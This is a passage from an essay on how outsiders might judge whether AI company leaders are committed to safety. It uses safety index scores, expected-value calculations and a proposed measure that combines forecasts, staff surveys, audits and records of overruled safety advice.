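Even Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause doesn't show whether its leaders are committed to safety. They might have withdrawn it openly because they had decided it was unworkable, or because it was about to become expensive. GovAI's researchers were unhappy at first about the loss of the pledge, although they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. After a closer look they became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on risk.

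After Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, its score barely changed, going from 2.67 in December 2025 to 2.66 in July 2026. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The higher grade may be fair, since the new policy is detailed and includes a yearly outside review. But a measure of willingness to make sacrifices should probably have fallen. The grade seems to measure the quality of the current document more than how long its promises are likely to last.

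A different test would have supported the scores. Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two in both 2025 editions, both held back models in 2026. If none of the other six companies did anything comparable, the chance that two companies picked at random would be the top two is 1 in 28. But the leading companies also have the most dangerous models to hold back. And anyone who picks a test after seeing the results can make a score look good or bad.

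There are too few companies for a test like this to settle the question. A useless score would rank four companies correctly 1 time in 24, and three companies 1 time in 6. If the true correlation between scores and later conduct were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the institute now grades nine.

### What follows for the expected-value argument

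These objections show that each kind of evidence is weak, but not that measurement is impossible. If it were impossible, the chance q that the leader who looks safer really is safer would be 0.5, and the expected benefit of choosing that leader, (2q − 1)D, would be zero however many lives (D) a correct choice could save. Leaders could still matter enormously, but nobody would have a reason to prefer one to another. Weak evidence, however, still moves q slightly away from 0.5. Boards and recruits who gave up on measurement would also still have to choose a leader, and would do so by impression.

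A more defensible conclusion is that outsiders can sort companies into broad groups but can't rank them within a group. In the July 2026 index, the widest gap between neighbours is between Google DeepMind, third with 2.01, and Meta, fourth with 1.32. Suppose q is 0.75 for two companies on opposite sides of that gap and 0.52 for two on the same side, and D is 40 million in both cases, as in the example of Erin and Felix. Choosing the company that looks safer then saves 20 million expected lives in the first case and 1.6 million in the second.

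This considerably weakens the original argument, which was about small differences in judgement, because a coarse ranking picks up only large ones. The difference between two fairly careful leaders could be worth millions of lives even if no one can tell which of them is better.

Not knowing the size of a difference is less of a problem than not knowing its direction. An engineer with two job offers that are otherwise equally good can choose the leader who looks safer as long as q is above 0.5, without any idea of D. (This assumes, as before, that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right one does good.) If the safer-looking option costs something, the engineer or board needs

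(2q − 1) × D > cost.

With q at 0.6 and a cost equivalent to 500 lives, D has to be more than 2,500. A board that is sure D is between 10,000 and 40 million can make the choice without narrowing the range. If D might be as low as 100, the board has to decide how likely the different values are, and its choice will depend mostly on the probability it gives to the largest ones.

Outsiders could also measure the external checks on leaders instead of the leaders' character. In the same example, with a 25% chance that the company's choices are decisive, expected deaths are about 41 million with Erin in charge and 80 million with Felix. An independent body that stopped one in ten of the catastrophic releases would save about 4 million expected lives under Erin and 8 million under Felix. Choosing between them with q at 0.6 saves 8 million. The independent body is therefore roughly as useful as the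 choice, and nobody has to work out which leader is more committed to safety.

Patell and Guest take this idea further with "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make a harmful choice difficult or impossible later. For AI systems these are mostly speculative, because developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse a request, and outsiders would struggle to verify that it would refuse. Ordinary checks, such as votes, contracts and laws, are at least easier to observe than motives.

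But leaders also influence the checks they face. They lobby for weaker laws and rewrite company policies. Even a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to enforce its decision, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. Leaders' character therefore still matters, especially before strong checks exist.

### A better measure

A better measure would combine evidence from several sources so that no single company department could control all of it. All four parts of this measure already exist in some form.

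The first is a set of predictions that outsiders register in advance. Anthropic publishes dated safety goals and reports whether it has met them, but GovAI points out that the company sets the goals and judges its own progress. An outside group could instead write the questions, such as whether a company will release a model before finishing the tests it has promised, and decide beforehand what evidence would count as a yes. It would then use companies' safety scores to estimate the probability of each answer.

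To see whether the scores help, the group could calculate the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower average means better forecasts. Suppose companies break three of ten pledges. A forecaster who gave every pledge a 30% chance of failing would get 0.21. One who used the scores to give a 60% chance to five pledges, including the three that failed, and 10% to the rest would get 0.125. Asking several questions a year about each company would also help make up for the small number of companies, but not completely, because one change of leadership could affect every answer about a company.

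Confidential staff surveys would add evidence that doesn't come from managers. In its risk framework, xAI says it intends to publish an employee survey on important future developments in AI, so at least one company accepts the general idea. A survey about managers is more sensitive, so an outside body would have to run it, report safety and product teams separately, leave out groups so small that managers could identify people, and fix the publication date before anyone saw the results.

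Auditors could check the resource figures. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. Anthropic's own policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but that review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. An auditor who is already going through a company's records could confirm with little extra work how much research compute went to safety, using one definition for every company.

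A record of overruled safety advice would be the most useful part and the hardest to get. OpenAI could publish how often its leaders reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and how often the board committee overrules the leaders, without revealing anything about its models. Staff can already read summaries of the group's recommendations, so many of them could notice a false count. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice are also expected to record their main decisions about risk and the reasons for them, and to keep these records for at least ten years in case the EU's AI Office requests them.

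This record would be easy to misread on its own. Suppose one company's safety team makes 40 recommendations in a year and its leaders reject four, while another's makes five and its leaders accept them all. The second company has the lower rejection rate, at 0% against 10%. But if 60% of its safety staff say in a confidential survey that they have held back advice because they expected a refusal, the lack of rejections probably means that its leaders are harder to approach.
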